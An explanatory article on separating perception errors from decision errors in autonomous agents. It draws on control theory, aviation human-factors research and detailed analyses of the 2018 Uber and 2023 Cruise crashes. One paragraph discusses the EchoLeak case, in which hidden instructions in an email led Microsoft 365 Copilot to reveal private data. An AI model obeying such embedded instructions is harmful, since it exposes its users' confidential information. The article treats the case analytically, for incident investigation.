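# Telling perception errors from decision errors when autonomous agents fail

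## What separates a perception error from a decision error

An autonomous agent, such as a driverless taxi or a language-model program that operates a computer, senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out without a person directing each step. Engineers usually divide this work into perception, which turns sensor signals into an estimate of the agent's situation, and decision-making (also called planning or control), which turns that estimate into an action. The agent can fail at either stage. For example, a car may hit a pedestrian because its software never detected anyone in the road, or because it detected the pedestrian correctly but braked too late.

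Perception errors and decision errors need different repairs. A missed pedestrian suggests a need for better cameras or more training images, and late braking for a different braking rule. An operator who confuses them can improve a component that already worked and send the vehicle back out with the fault still in it.

### Notation and definitions

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe perception and action using notation from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback. They use x for the true state of the world, which for a car means its position, speed, heading and distance to the vehicle in front. A perception module h produces an observation or estimate y = h(x, e), where e is the environment, meaning light, fog, rain and anything else that alters the sensor signals. A controller g turns the estimate into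 an action u = g(y), such as an amount of throttle, brake or steering. The next state of the world is f(x, u), which expands to f(x, g(h(x, e))).

Miao and colleagues use adaptive cruise control as their running example, a system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Two neural networks estimate that distance and the car's offset from the centre of the lane, and both estimates can get worse in rain and fog. For comparison, they define a perfect observer, h*, which returns the correct value for every state in any weather.

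A *perception error* is a difference between the state of the world and the agent's estimate of it that matters to the task. The difference has to matter because every estimate is somewhat inaccurate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists four main kinds of error about objects on the road: a missed object, a phantom object, an object put in the wrong class, and an object with a wrong position, size or other parameter. Any of these may be harmless. If a car brakes for a cyclist it has classified as a pedestrian, the wrong label may have made no difference. The usual accuracy scores for object detectors cannot separate harmless errors from dangerous ones, because they measure how well detections match the truth, not what the driving software does next. A detector that misses a pedestrian for two seconds straight can get the same average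 score as one that misses the pedestrian in the same number of frames scattered over a minute.

A *decision error* is an action that would be wrong even if the agent's estimate of the world were true. If a car travelling at 20 m/s estimates that a stationary obstacle is 20 m ahead and holds its speed, it makes a decision error whatever the real distance is. One run can contain both kinds of error, and some failures contain neither. For example, if the brakes deliver half the force that the controller commanded, the fault lies in the machinery that f describes.

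The agent works in a *closed loop*, meaning that its actions affect what it senses next, so errors feed back. For example, misreading the lane offset can make a car steer too hard and end up at an angle to the lane, where its camera may have a worse view of the markings. A bad estimate late in a run can therefore result from an earlier bad action, just as a bad action can result from an earlier bad estimate.

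The standard way to look for the faulty part is a *substitution test*: replace one component's output with the correct one, leave the rest alone, and see whether the failure disappears. To test perception, one runs f(x, g(h*(x))) in place of the original loop. This requires a simulator or a real rerun, not just an edited log of the failed run, because once the car brakes earlier than it did, its position and camera input differ at every later moment.

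### A braking example

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 m. Its rule is to brake when the estimated gap is 45 m or less, which leaves 5 m to spare.

If perception overestimates the gap by 10 m, the estimate is 55 m when the true gap is 45 m, so the car doesn't brake yet. Braking starts when the estimate falls to 45 m, at a true gap of 35 m, which is 5 m too late to stop. The car reaches the obstacle at a speed of √(v² − 2ad), where d is the braking distance available. That gives √(400 − 350), or about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

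Substituting the correct gap prevents the crash, but so does raising the threshold to 55 m with the bad estimate left in place. The first result therefore suggests a perception error but doesn't establish one.

| Error in the estimate | Rule: brake at | True gap when braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45 m | 45 m | stops 5 m short |
| 10 m too long | 45 m | 35 m | hits at about 7 m/s |
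| 10 m too long | 55 m | 45 m | stops 5 m short |
| none | 55 m | 55 m | stops 15 m short |

Under the substitution test, both parts are at fault. The definition of a decision error seems to place the fault in perception alone, since an estimate of 50 m, taken as true, gives no reason to brake yet. A perception engineer could fairly object that everyone involved knew cameras misjudge distance, and that a rule with 5 m of slack requires more accuracy than the camera could deliver.

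Which component is at fault depends on how much perception error the specification allowed beforehand. If it allowed up to 4 m, the 45 m rule is sound, because in the worst permitted case the car starts braking at 41 m and still stops in time. The 10 m error is then out of specification, so perception is at fault. If the specification allowed 10 m, perception is within its limit and the rule is at fault, because it needed a threshold of at least 50 m. In general, the threshold minus the allowance must be at least 40 m. A 42 m rule with a 4 m allowance fails that condition, so a 10 m perception error would put both components at fault. If nobody stated an allowance, there is no definite answer to which component failed, only a choice about which is cheaper to change.

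*Modeling Perception Errors* draws a similar conclusion for driving software generally, that only the combination of the two subsystems can be adequate or inadequate. This also applies to runs that end well. If the car has a 35 m braking rule and a sensor that reads 10 m too short, it brakes at a true distance of 45 m and stops safely. Repairing the sensor makes it brake at 35 m and crash at 7 m/s.

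Researchers have formalized the allowed error as a perception contract, which specifies the estimates that perception may return in each true state. This set is small enough to permit a proof that the whole system is safe. Miao and colleagues use a related idea to repair a system without changing its neural networks. For each reading, their added module works out which true states could have produced it and passes the riskiest of them to the controller. In simulations of 45 cruise-control scenarios that had all ended in a safety violation, the module kept the car safe in 33, and the corrected drives took 2.8 percent longer on average. They attribute the remaining failures to the range of possible states the module computes, which they had learned from data and which did not always include the real state. The repair could count as a perception fix, because it changes the estimate, or as a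 decision fix, because it adds caution to a reading that is as wrong as before.

### When estimation and control can be designed apart

Estimating the state and choosing the action can be treated as separate design problems when three conditions hold. The system must be linear, so that the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus noise. The cost must be quadratic, growing with the square of the distance from the target and the square of the control effort. The noise must be Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve. Under the *separation principle*, an engineer can then design the controller as if the state were known exactly, design the best estimator (a Kalman filter) from the sensor and noise models, and combine the two to get the best possible system. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the resulting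 control law as u = −Kx̂, where x̂ is the estimate of the state and K is the gain that would be optimal if the state were known. Replacing the state with its estimate and changing nothing else is called *certainty equivalence*.

A one-dimensional sketch shows why it works. Some algebra reduces the part of the cost that depends on the action to the form (u + Kx)², up to a constant weight. It is zero when u = −Kx. The controller has no access to x, only to x̂, so write x as x̂ plus an error that averages zero given the measurements so far. The expected cost becomes

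(u + Kx̂)² + K² × (variance of the estimation error).

Choosing u = −Kx̂ removes the first term. The second term depends on the sensors and the noise, and no choice of u changes it. Blame is easy to assign here because the loss from poor control and the loss from poor estimation add up.

The braking car falls outside this class because braking 5 m early wastes a little time, while braking 5 m late can cause a collision. Suppose perception is right on average but reads 10 m too long on half of all approaches and 10 m too short on the other half. The 45 m rule, which works when the gap is known, now leads to a crash on half of all approaches. Under the 55 m rule, the car starts braking at 45 m or 65 m and never crashes. Whoever writes g therefore has to know how large the errors in h are.

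Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, call this allowance for uncertainty "caution". They also describe a second habit of good controllers, "probing", which means acting partly in order to learn. A driver who cannot make out a shape at the roadside slows down partly to get a longer look, and a robot moves its camera to see behind a box. The quality of the next estimate then depends on the present action, so the controller can influence the variance term in the sum above.

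Control theorists call this influence of actions on later uncertainty the dual effect. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains that a system has no dual effect of second order if past actions do not affect the variance of its estimation error. Bar-Shalom and Tse argued in 1974 that, for linear dynamics and quadratic cost, certainty equivalence holds if and only if this condition is met. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) gives a counterexample in which actions affect the estimation error but the certainty-equivalent controller is still optimal. The absence of a dual effect is therefore sufficient for certainty equivalence in this class of problems, but not necessary.

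Outside the class there is no such guarantee. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) notes in its review of the field that separation fails when the agent's policy determines what it observes, and the controller then has to weigh immediate cost against gaining information. Certainty equivalence can fail even with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. It does so in Hans Witsenhausen's counterexample, where two controllers act one after the other and the second has no access to what the first observed. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) attributes the subject's technical difficulty to the circular dependence between control and observation, and finds that some early treatments used invalid shortcuts to avoid it.

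A weaker form of separation holds much more widely, provided the perception system outputs more than a single number. In *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025), the estimate is a probability distribution over states, given everything observed so far. One function maps the history of observations to that distribution, and a second maps the distribution to an action. For the braking car with the erratic sensor, a reading of 50 m would become "40 m or 60 m, equally likely". If the controller failed to brake given that estimate, it would be making a decision error by the plain definition, without any argument about slack. If the estimate were overconfident ("50 m, certainly"), the error would be in perception. Much of the disagreement over the braking example arises because the estimate doesn't include its uncertainty.

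### The distinction in accident research on people

Accident researchers used a similar division to study pilots before anyone applied it to driverless cars. In 1988 the engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as the perception of the elements in one's surroundings, the comprehension of their meaning, and the projection of their status into the near future. A pilot may overlook the altimeter, read it without realizing that the aircraft is too low for the terrain, or realize this but fail to foresee how soon the aircraft will reach the ridge. Endsley's model treats the decision as a separate stage that follows all three levels. A perception error in the broad sense likewise includes failures at any of these levels. Projection is harder to classify because engineers may put it in the planning software, but a forecast of where a pedestrian will be in two seconds is still an estimate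 about the world.

Endsley holds that errors come from a mistaken picture of the situation more often than people assume. In an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), she said that people who go wrong have often made the right decision for what they think is happening. But in her 1995 study of human error in aircraft accidents, 26.6 percent of cases involved poor decisions by crews who appeared to have adequate situation awareness. To measure awareness separately from performance, researchers stopped flight simulations midway and questioned the pilots about the situation, which is about as directly as anyone can measure a person's picture of it.

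Investigators of real crashes cannot pause events as they unfold, so they rely on classification. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) presents a scheme known as HFACS, whose original version drew on more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. It sorts aircrew errors into skill-based errors (such as skipping a checklist item), decision errors and perceptual errors. In a decision error, the pilot acts as intended, but the plan is wrong for the situation. Perceptual errors arise when a pilot's perception differs from reality, though Shappell and Wiegmann count only the pilot's response to an illusion as the error, not the illusion itself. Their example is the "black-hole" approach, in which an aircraft flying at night over a dark lake or an empty plain seems higher than it is. Pilots learn about this illusion and are taught to trust their instruments,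 but some still fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Perceptual errors in HFACS therefore involve a good deal of decision-making, because the pilot had a second source of information and did not use it.

Later users separated the two kinds of error differently. An earlier US military chart, reproduced in the *human factor analysis flip book*, lists "perception errors" among the acts that lead directly to an accident. Version 7.0 of the US Department of Defense's HFACS guide lists sensory misperception only as a precondition, a circumstance that makes an unsafe act more likely. Errors of judgment and decision-making remain among the acts, as does a breakdown in visual scan, or a failure to look in the right places. If a dark lake fooled a pilot, the misperception would therefore be an act in the earlier chart but a precondition in version 7.0.

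### Agents with no explicit estimate

Investigators of many newer agents face the same problem as those who study pilots. An end-to-end driving network takes in camera pixels and outputs steering and braking. A language model takes in text or screenshots and outputs the next command. Neither has to produce a separate estimate y. Such a network can still be written as g(h(x, e)), but there are too many ways to do it. If the split comes after the first layer, nearly everything counts as decision, and if it comes before the last, nearly everything counts as perception. Unless some internal quantity tracks, say, the gap in metres, no split is better than another, and the substitution test has no estimate to overwrite.

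In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt the human-factors approach to AI systems. They sort an agent's errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. Their example is a coding assistant that has to add payments through the Stripe service to a website. The assistant makes an observation error if it overlooks an existing endpoint (an address where the site's code accepts requests) and plans a duplicate. It makes an understanding error if it misses that a subscription means charging customers again every month. Both are perception errors in the broad sense. Building its own form for card details when Stripe supplies a safer one is a decision error, and leaving out error handling when it writes the code is an action execution error. Ezell and colleagues present the categories as analytical tools for suggesting hypotheses,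 and do not assume that the agent has human-like mental states or that its computation runs through these stages.

If the agent writes out its reasoning, that can stand in for the missing estimate. A line stating that no payment endpoint exists is good evidence that the agent had a false picture of its environment, but not proof, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation behind its actions. An investigator can also add a sentence to the input stating that the endpoint exists, run the task again several times, and see whether the duplicate still appears. This test is cruder than correcting a distance in metres, because the added sentence supplies a fact but also draws the model's attention to it and may hint at what to do.

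In 2025, researchers told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a vulnerability in its workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues write that the model may have failed to tell the attacker's commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified the commands as malicious and complied anyway. The first would be a perception error and the second a decision error, and the public advisories are consistent with both. To tell which occurred, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and any reasoning traces. Without those records, the investigator would have to infer both what the agent took to be true and what it was trying to do from its behaviour alone.

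## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died after being hit by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human at the controls. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

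The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last ten seconds before impact from the system's logs, which record both its estimates and its actions.

### The last six seconds

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) ahead. She was crossing from left to right, away from any crosswalk, and the car was in the right-hand lane at 44 mph (20 m/s). From 5.2 seconds before impact, the labels came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

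| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | static | none |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | static | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and next lane | none |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | static | none |
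| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | static, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | recognises an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | operator takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (17 m/s), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had lost a little speed by then because it was due to turn right at the next junction, not because it was reacting to her.

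The system detected Herzberg early and tracked her until the crash, but it predicted her path incorrectly. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as a stationary object and planned to pass on the right, the side she was walking towards. That plan would have been sensible for a stationary object, so up to this point the log shows a perception error but no decision error.

### The design rules

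Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and its goal, which depended on its label. An object in a traffic lane labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" generally got the goal of following that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, because the design did not account for jaywalking. The software could still project a pedestrian's path from observed speed and direction, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

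The tracking history was the list of places where the sensors had already found the object. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using that list and treated the object as new. This explains the pattern in the table. Right after a change, the software had only one position and no record of movement, so it predicted that the object would stay still. If the label lasted until the next reading, the software applied the goal and predicted a path along the next lane. Neither prediction had her crossing in front of the car.

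Other rules covered emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the system began "action suppression", holding back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when this period began. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, which would make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. After the second had passed, the system braked if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the crash.

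The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to choose between competing commands. Later accounts tend to confuse this with Uber's own braking rules. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, states that Uber had disabled its self-driving system's emergency braking. In fact, Uber's system could brake at up to 7 m/s² in an emergency, but only after the one-second delay and only if braking that hard would prevent the collision.

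### Replacing one part at a time

Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, use the Tempe crash to show why a log is not enough to find the faulty component. The log shows that the car detected Herzberg and followed its own planned path, which rules out a detection failure and a control fault. But it doesn't show whether her predicted path was wrong because the prediction software was flawed or because perception kept supplying wrong labels. They propose running the substitution test in a simulator, where the true state of the world is available. On a benchmark of real bugs, their tool identified the right component every time. The benchmark used open-source driving software, however, so for Uber's system the test has to be a thought experiment based on the published rules.

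To stop in time, the system had to recognise the danger by about 2.2 seconds before the crash. The car was then about 42 m from the point of impact, the distance it needed to stop within its own braking limits. (The author calculated these and the later braking estimates from the logged speeds.) If a substitution puts Herzberg on a crossing path before that deadline, the car stops in time, and suppression never begins because the situation is not yet an emergency.

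Suppose first that the system had labelled Herzberg a pedestrian throughout. It would still have assigned her no goal, but it would have kept her tracking history and could have projected her path from her movement. This would probably have prevented the crash, partly because the label was steady and not only because it was correct. If the system had switched to the correct label only at 2.6 seconds before impact, it would have discarded the history, as it did with any other change of label.

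It is also unclear why the label was missing. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian except near a crosswalk. One passage in the NTSB report supports this, but another states that the system could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would jaywalk. If the first account is right, the label was missing by design, and training on more images would not have added it.

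If the labels had still been wrong but the software had kept its memory of past positions, it might or might not have predicted that Herzberg would enter the car's lane. She walked about 30 feet across the road between detection and impact, at a steady pace of roughly 1.7 m/s, and a straight line through her first few positions would have pointed into that lane. But the software combined her position history with the goal, and a "vehicle" label shifted the prediction toward travel along the next lane. The published rules don't show which would have had more influence.

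A clearer test is to replace the predicted path with the true one. If this is done more than about 2.2 seconds before impact, the car stops, so the error in the predicted path affected the outcome. The prediction module may not have been defective, though, because it was working from labels that kept changing and a history that was repeatedly lost.

The suppression rule took effect 1.2 seconds before impact, when the system finally had Herzberg's position and path roughly right. It still mislabeled her as a bicycle, but it should have braked for any object in the car's lane, so suppressing braking was a decision error. Removing suppression alone would have changed little, though. Avoiding the collision at that point required braking at about 8.4 m/s², which was over Uber's limit, so the system would have started its gradual slowdown immediately. The alert would have sounded a second earlier,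 but the car would have braked hard only if Uber had also removed the rule against braking to soften a crash.

The table below assumes that both rules are gone and that braking starts 1.2 seconds before the original impact, 22 m from Herzberg.

| Braking | Estimated speed at impact |
|---|---|
| what happened | 17 m/s |
| up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limit in 2018) | 14 to 16 m/s |
| up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ (Uber's later limit) | 10 m/s |
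| 7 m/s² at once | 8 m/s |
| 9 m/s² at once (about what the road surface allowed) | stops just short |

An impact at 8 m/s carries about a fifth of the energy of one at 17 m/s. That figure ignores the time brakes take to build up. Under Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, even immediate braking would have taken only a few metres per second off the impact speed (second row). The decision error lay in several rules, each of which Uber had adopted to keep the car from overreacting to a perception system the company did not trust.

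The last part to replace is the operator, who looked down for five of the last six seconds. Police found that a driver in the same car could see a person at the crossing point from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that the car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. This estimate looks conservative, since a full stop at the road's limit takes about 21 m and the car was still 22 m away 1.2 seconds before impact. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green disputes the NTSB's conclusion, arguing that supervising a reliable machine differs from driving and that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg too. His objection weakens the claim about what a typical employee would have done, but an operator who was watching and ready to brake had time to stop.

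### What the simulations add

Volvo simulated how its factory-fitted system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. Emergency braking started 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 runs, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it tests only the braking policy. Still, Volvo's braking began only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency, which suggests the crash was largely preventable even that late.

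Uber changed most of the rules before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software could now assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on after moving Uber's own radars to another frequency. It reported no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at no more than 25 mph.

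Uber also simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her. This is a weak substitution test because it replaced many parts at once. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the new version contained other changes besides those to prediction and emergency handling. The simulation does show that changes before the emergency braking stage were enough to avoid the crash, because the car braked too early for the emergency rules to matter. It can't separate the effect of the label from that of the memory or the goal, and it gives no evidence about the suppression rule.

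### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails), and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board did not list any part of the driving system as a cause or contributing factor. It made six recommendations on safety management and the regulation of testing, but did not recommend changes to perception, prediction or braking.

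The board examined the software, and its report is the source for nearly everything above. It reasoned that a system under development is bound to make mistakes, so the risk depends on the safeguards around it. A stated allowance for perception error follows the same logic. In its test programme, Uber allowed for the driving system to misjudge a scene and relied on the operator to catch the mistake. By that standard, the software's failure was of a kind Uber expected, but the operator's was not. For an engineer who wants the car to drive with nobody in the seat, the operator is not part of the system, so the prediction rules are at fault.

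The two answers also lead to different repairs. Making the operator more attentive would not have fixed the software, which discarded a pedestrian's tracking history whenever it reclassified her, and improving the software's predictions would still have left an unsupervised employee to catch the next fault.

Whether the operator failed a reasonable standard is a separate question. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down, while her phone streamed a television show, and she glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. But she had completed the same route 73 times, and Uber had removed the second employee from its cars about five months earlier. Its supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the cars, yet they found 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB writes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.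 Relying on an operator to pay unbroken attention for hours is like using a braking rule that needs a more accurate camera than the car has. If the requirement is unrealistic, responsibility shifts to whoever set it, which roughly matches the contributing factors.

Green goes further, arguing that the board's own analysis doesn't support singling out the operator. He suggests that accident investigators use "probable cause" to mean the last event before the harm, and list earlier events as contributing factors. This would explain why the board puts Uber's management second, but not why it leaves out the driving system, since the suppression rule operated during the same final second. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety and security, reverses the board's order by classing the crash as a breakdown between perceiving and acting, "compounded by weak oversight".

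By law, the NTSB does not assign blame, and its reports cannot be used as evidence in a suit for damages. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) quotes the NTSB's chair at the time, who called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) match eight of the investigation's findings to the people or bodies responsible. They judge that seven of the eight contributed causally, including four that concern Uber. The legal outcome was narrower, as the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court, so no court tested its civil liability. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a person who takes the blame for a system's outputs without having created them.

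## The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 m) with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries. Nobody was inside the taxi, so unlike the Tempe crash, this one involved no inattentive operator in the vehicle.

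Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports but redacted parts of Exponent's as confidential. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) drew harsher conclusions from the same documents.

### The sequence

The robotaxi and a Nissan Sentra were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The table gives times relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

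| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | she enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | she leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | the Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | the software loses her track, then regains it only intermittently |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | she lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 m ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | the software commands braking and steering |
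| 0 | 18.6 | the robotaxi hits her and records a side impact |
| 0.23 | | its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | it stops |
| 1.83 | | it starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | | a mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | it comes to rest |

### Before the first impact

Exponent found that the software had detected the woman 38 seconds before the impact, classified her correctly and tracked her until shortly after the Nissan hit her. It had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But it checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path, so it did not slow down.

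Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor. It calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian would have prevented contact, which was 2.1 seconds after the Nissan struck her. These figures suggest that software that treated a collision in the next lane as a hazard would have had more than enough time to brake, although Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Exponent estimates that people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest drivers could have braked in time.

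Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up earlier. It more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds the woman was in its lane, because it correctly predicted that she would be clear before it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with California's rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks, which requires drivers to slow down or take other action as necessary. If he is right, the car made a decision error even though its prediction was accurate.

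### Why the car pulled over

A car that stays in a traffic lane after a minor collision blocks the road and may be hit from behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a post-collision response designed to limit safety risks and disruption, often by having the car pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a safe, controlled stop. Robotaxis stranded in the street had already drawn heavy criticism in San Francisco.

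The car's response depended partly on what it had hit and which side of it had made contact. The collision software determined the side from the object's tracked position just before impact. By then the woman was low and close to the bumper, and the lidars had only one raised leg in view, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose an "outermost lane stop" over an emergency stop.

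A further error set the car moving again. It had stopped in the outermost lane, where this manoeuvre is supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software therefore did not classify the position as a stopping place, and the car drove off a twentieth of a second after stopping.

A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped dragging her because her body resisted its motion and its left rear wheel turned differently from the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving capability. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

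Exponent names the false side impact as the root cause of the dragging and the map error as a contributing factor. The substitution test does not support this ranking. The car would have made an emergency stop if it had identified the correct point of impact, whatever the map contained, and it would presumably have stayed where it was if the map had been correct, even if it had still registered a side impact. Restoring the label "pedestrian" would have made no difference, because the collision software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a possible person.

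The pullover looks like a perception error, since the car carried out the response its designers had chosen for a side impact. By the definition used here, it was also a decision error, because driving off without checking would have been wrong even if the car's estimate had been true. The car would have just struck a possible pedestrian with its side at more than 18 mph, and it was no longer tracking that person, who could still have ended up under the wheels. Koopman makes a similar criticism, calling it poor system design for a car to move by itself after hitting something it presumes may be a person.

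### What the recall repaired

Cruise's engineers and safety staff first considered fixing the cars' perception. The day after the crash, they asked whether to ground the fleet until it could better detect pedestrians, including anyone under a car. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided the data did not justify a shutdown.

On 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 driving systems (recall 23E-086). It described the defect as the car pulling over after a collision when it should have stayed still. The remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem, which Cruise wrote would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

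Cruise did not explain in the filing how the update achieved this. The subsystem both classified the collision and selected the response, so engineers could have improved its estimate of the point of impact or made it keep the car stopped in more situations. However, Cruise described the defect in terms of the response and mentioned no change to the sensors, the tracking or the map. *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also describes the recall in terms of post-collision behaviour. These descriptions suggest, but don't prove, that Cruise made the decision safer when the subsystem was uncertain.

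A calculation shows why that can be the better repair. Let p be the probability that someone is trapped after a collision of this kind, H the harm of driving on if so, and C the harm of standing still. The car should stay put whenever pH is greater than C. If H is a thousand times C, the car should move only when p is below one in a thousand. Its perception system would then have to rule out a person under the car with 99.9 percent confidence, in an area its sensors barely cover. A rule of staying put only requires the software to register a collision with something other than a motor vehicle, which it did on 2 October.

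Such crashes are rare, which strengthens the case. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Engineers would have few real examples for training a better detector, and would need an enormous amount of driving to test it on the road. They could much more easily check that a car stays still after a simulated collision.

Waiting also gives the system a chance to improve its estimate, which makes it a form of probing. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona had video and sound from the car within about 5 seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. According to interview notes that Quinn Emanuel could not verify, one staff member described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and hearing bumps. If the car had waited, a person could have checked the scene before it moved.

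A rule that cars stay put after a collision would have prevented the dragging, but not the first impact. Cars that stop after every minor bump will also obstruct traffic and sometimes emergency vehicles. Changing only this rule leaves the false estimate in place for every other rule that depends on it.

### Exponent and Koopman compared

The strongest support for a more cautious rule is Exponent's conclusion that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. That driver might not have known where the woman was either, but would have stayed still because of that uncertainty.

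Exponent makes this comparison at the end of its conclusions, after naming the misclassified impact as the root cause. Koopman gives the comparison much more weight. He argues that the car should have needed permission from remote staff to move, and that no car should move after a collision until the position of everyone nearby is known, including anyone underneath. He gives the map error less weight, because maps will always contain some errors and the system has to tolerate them.

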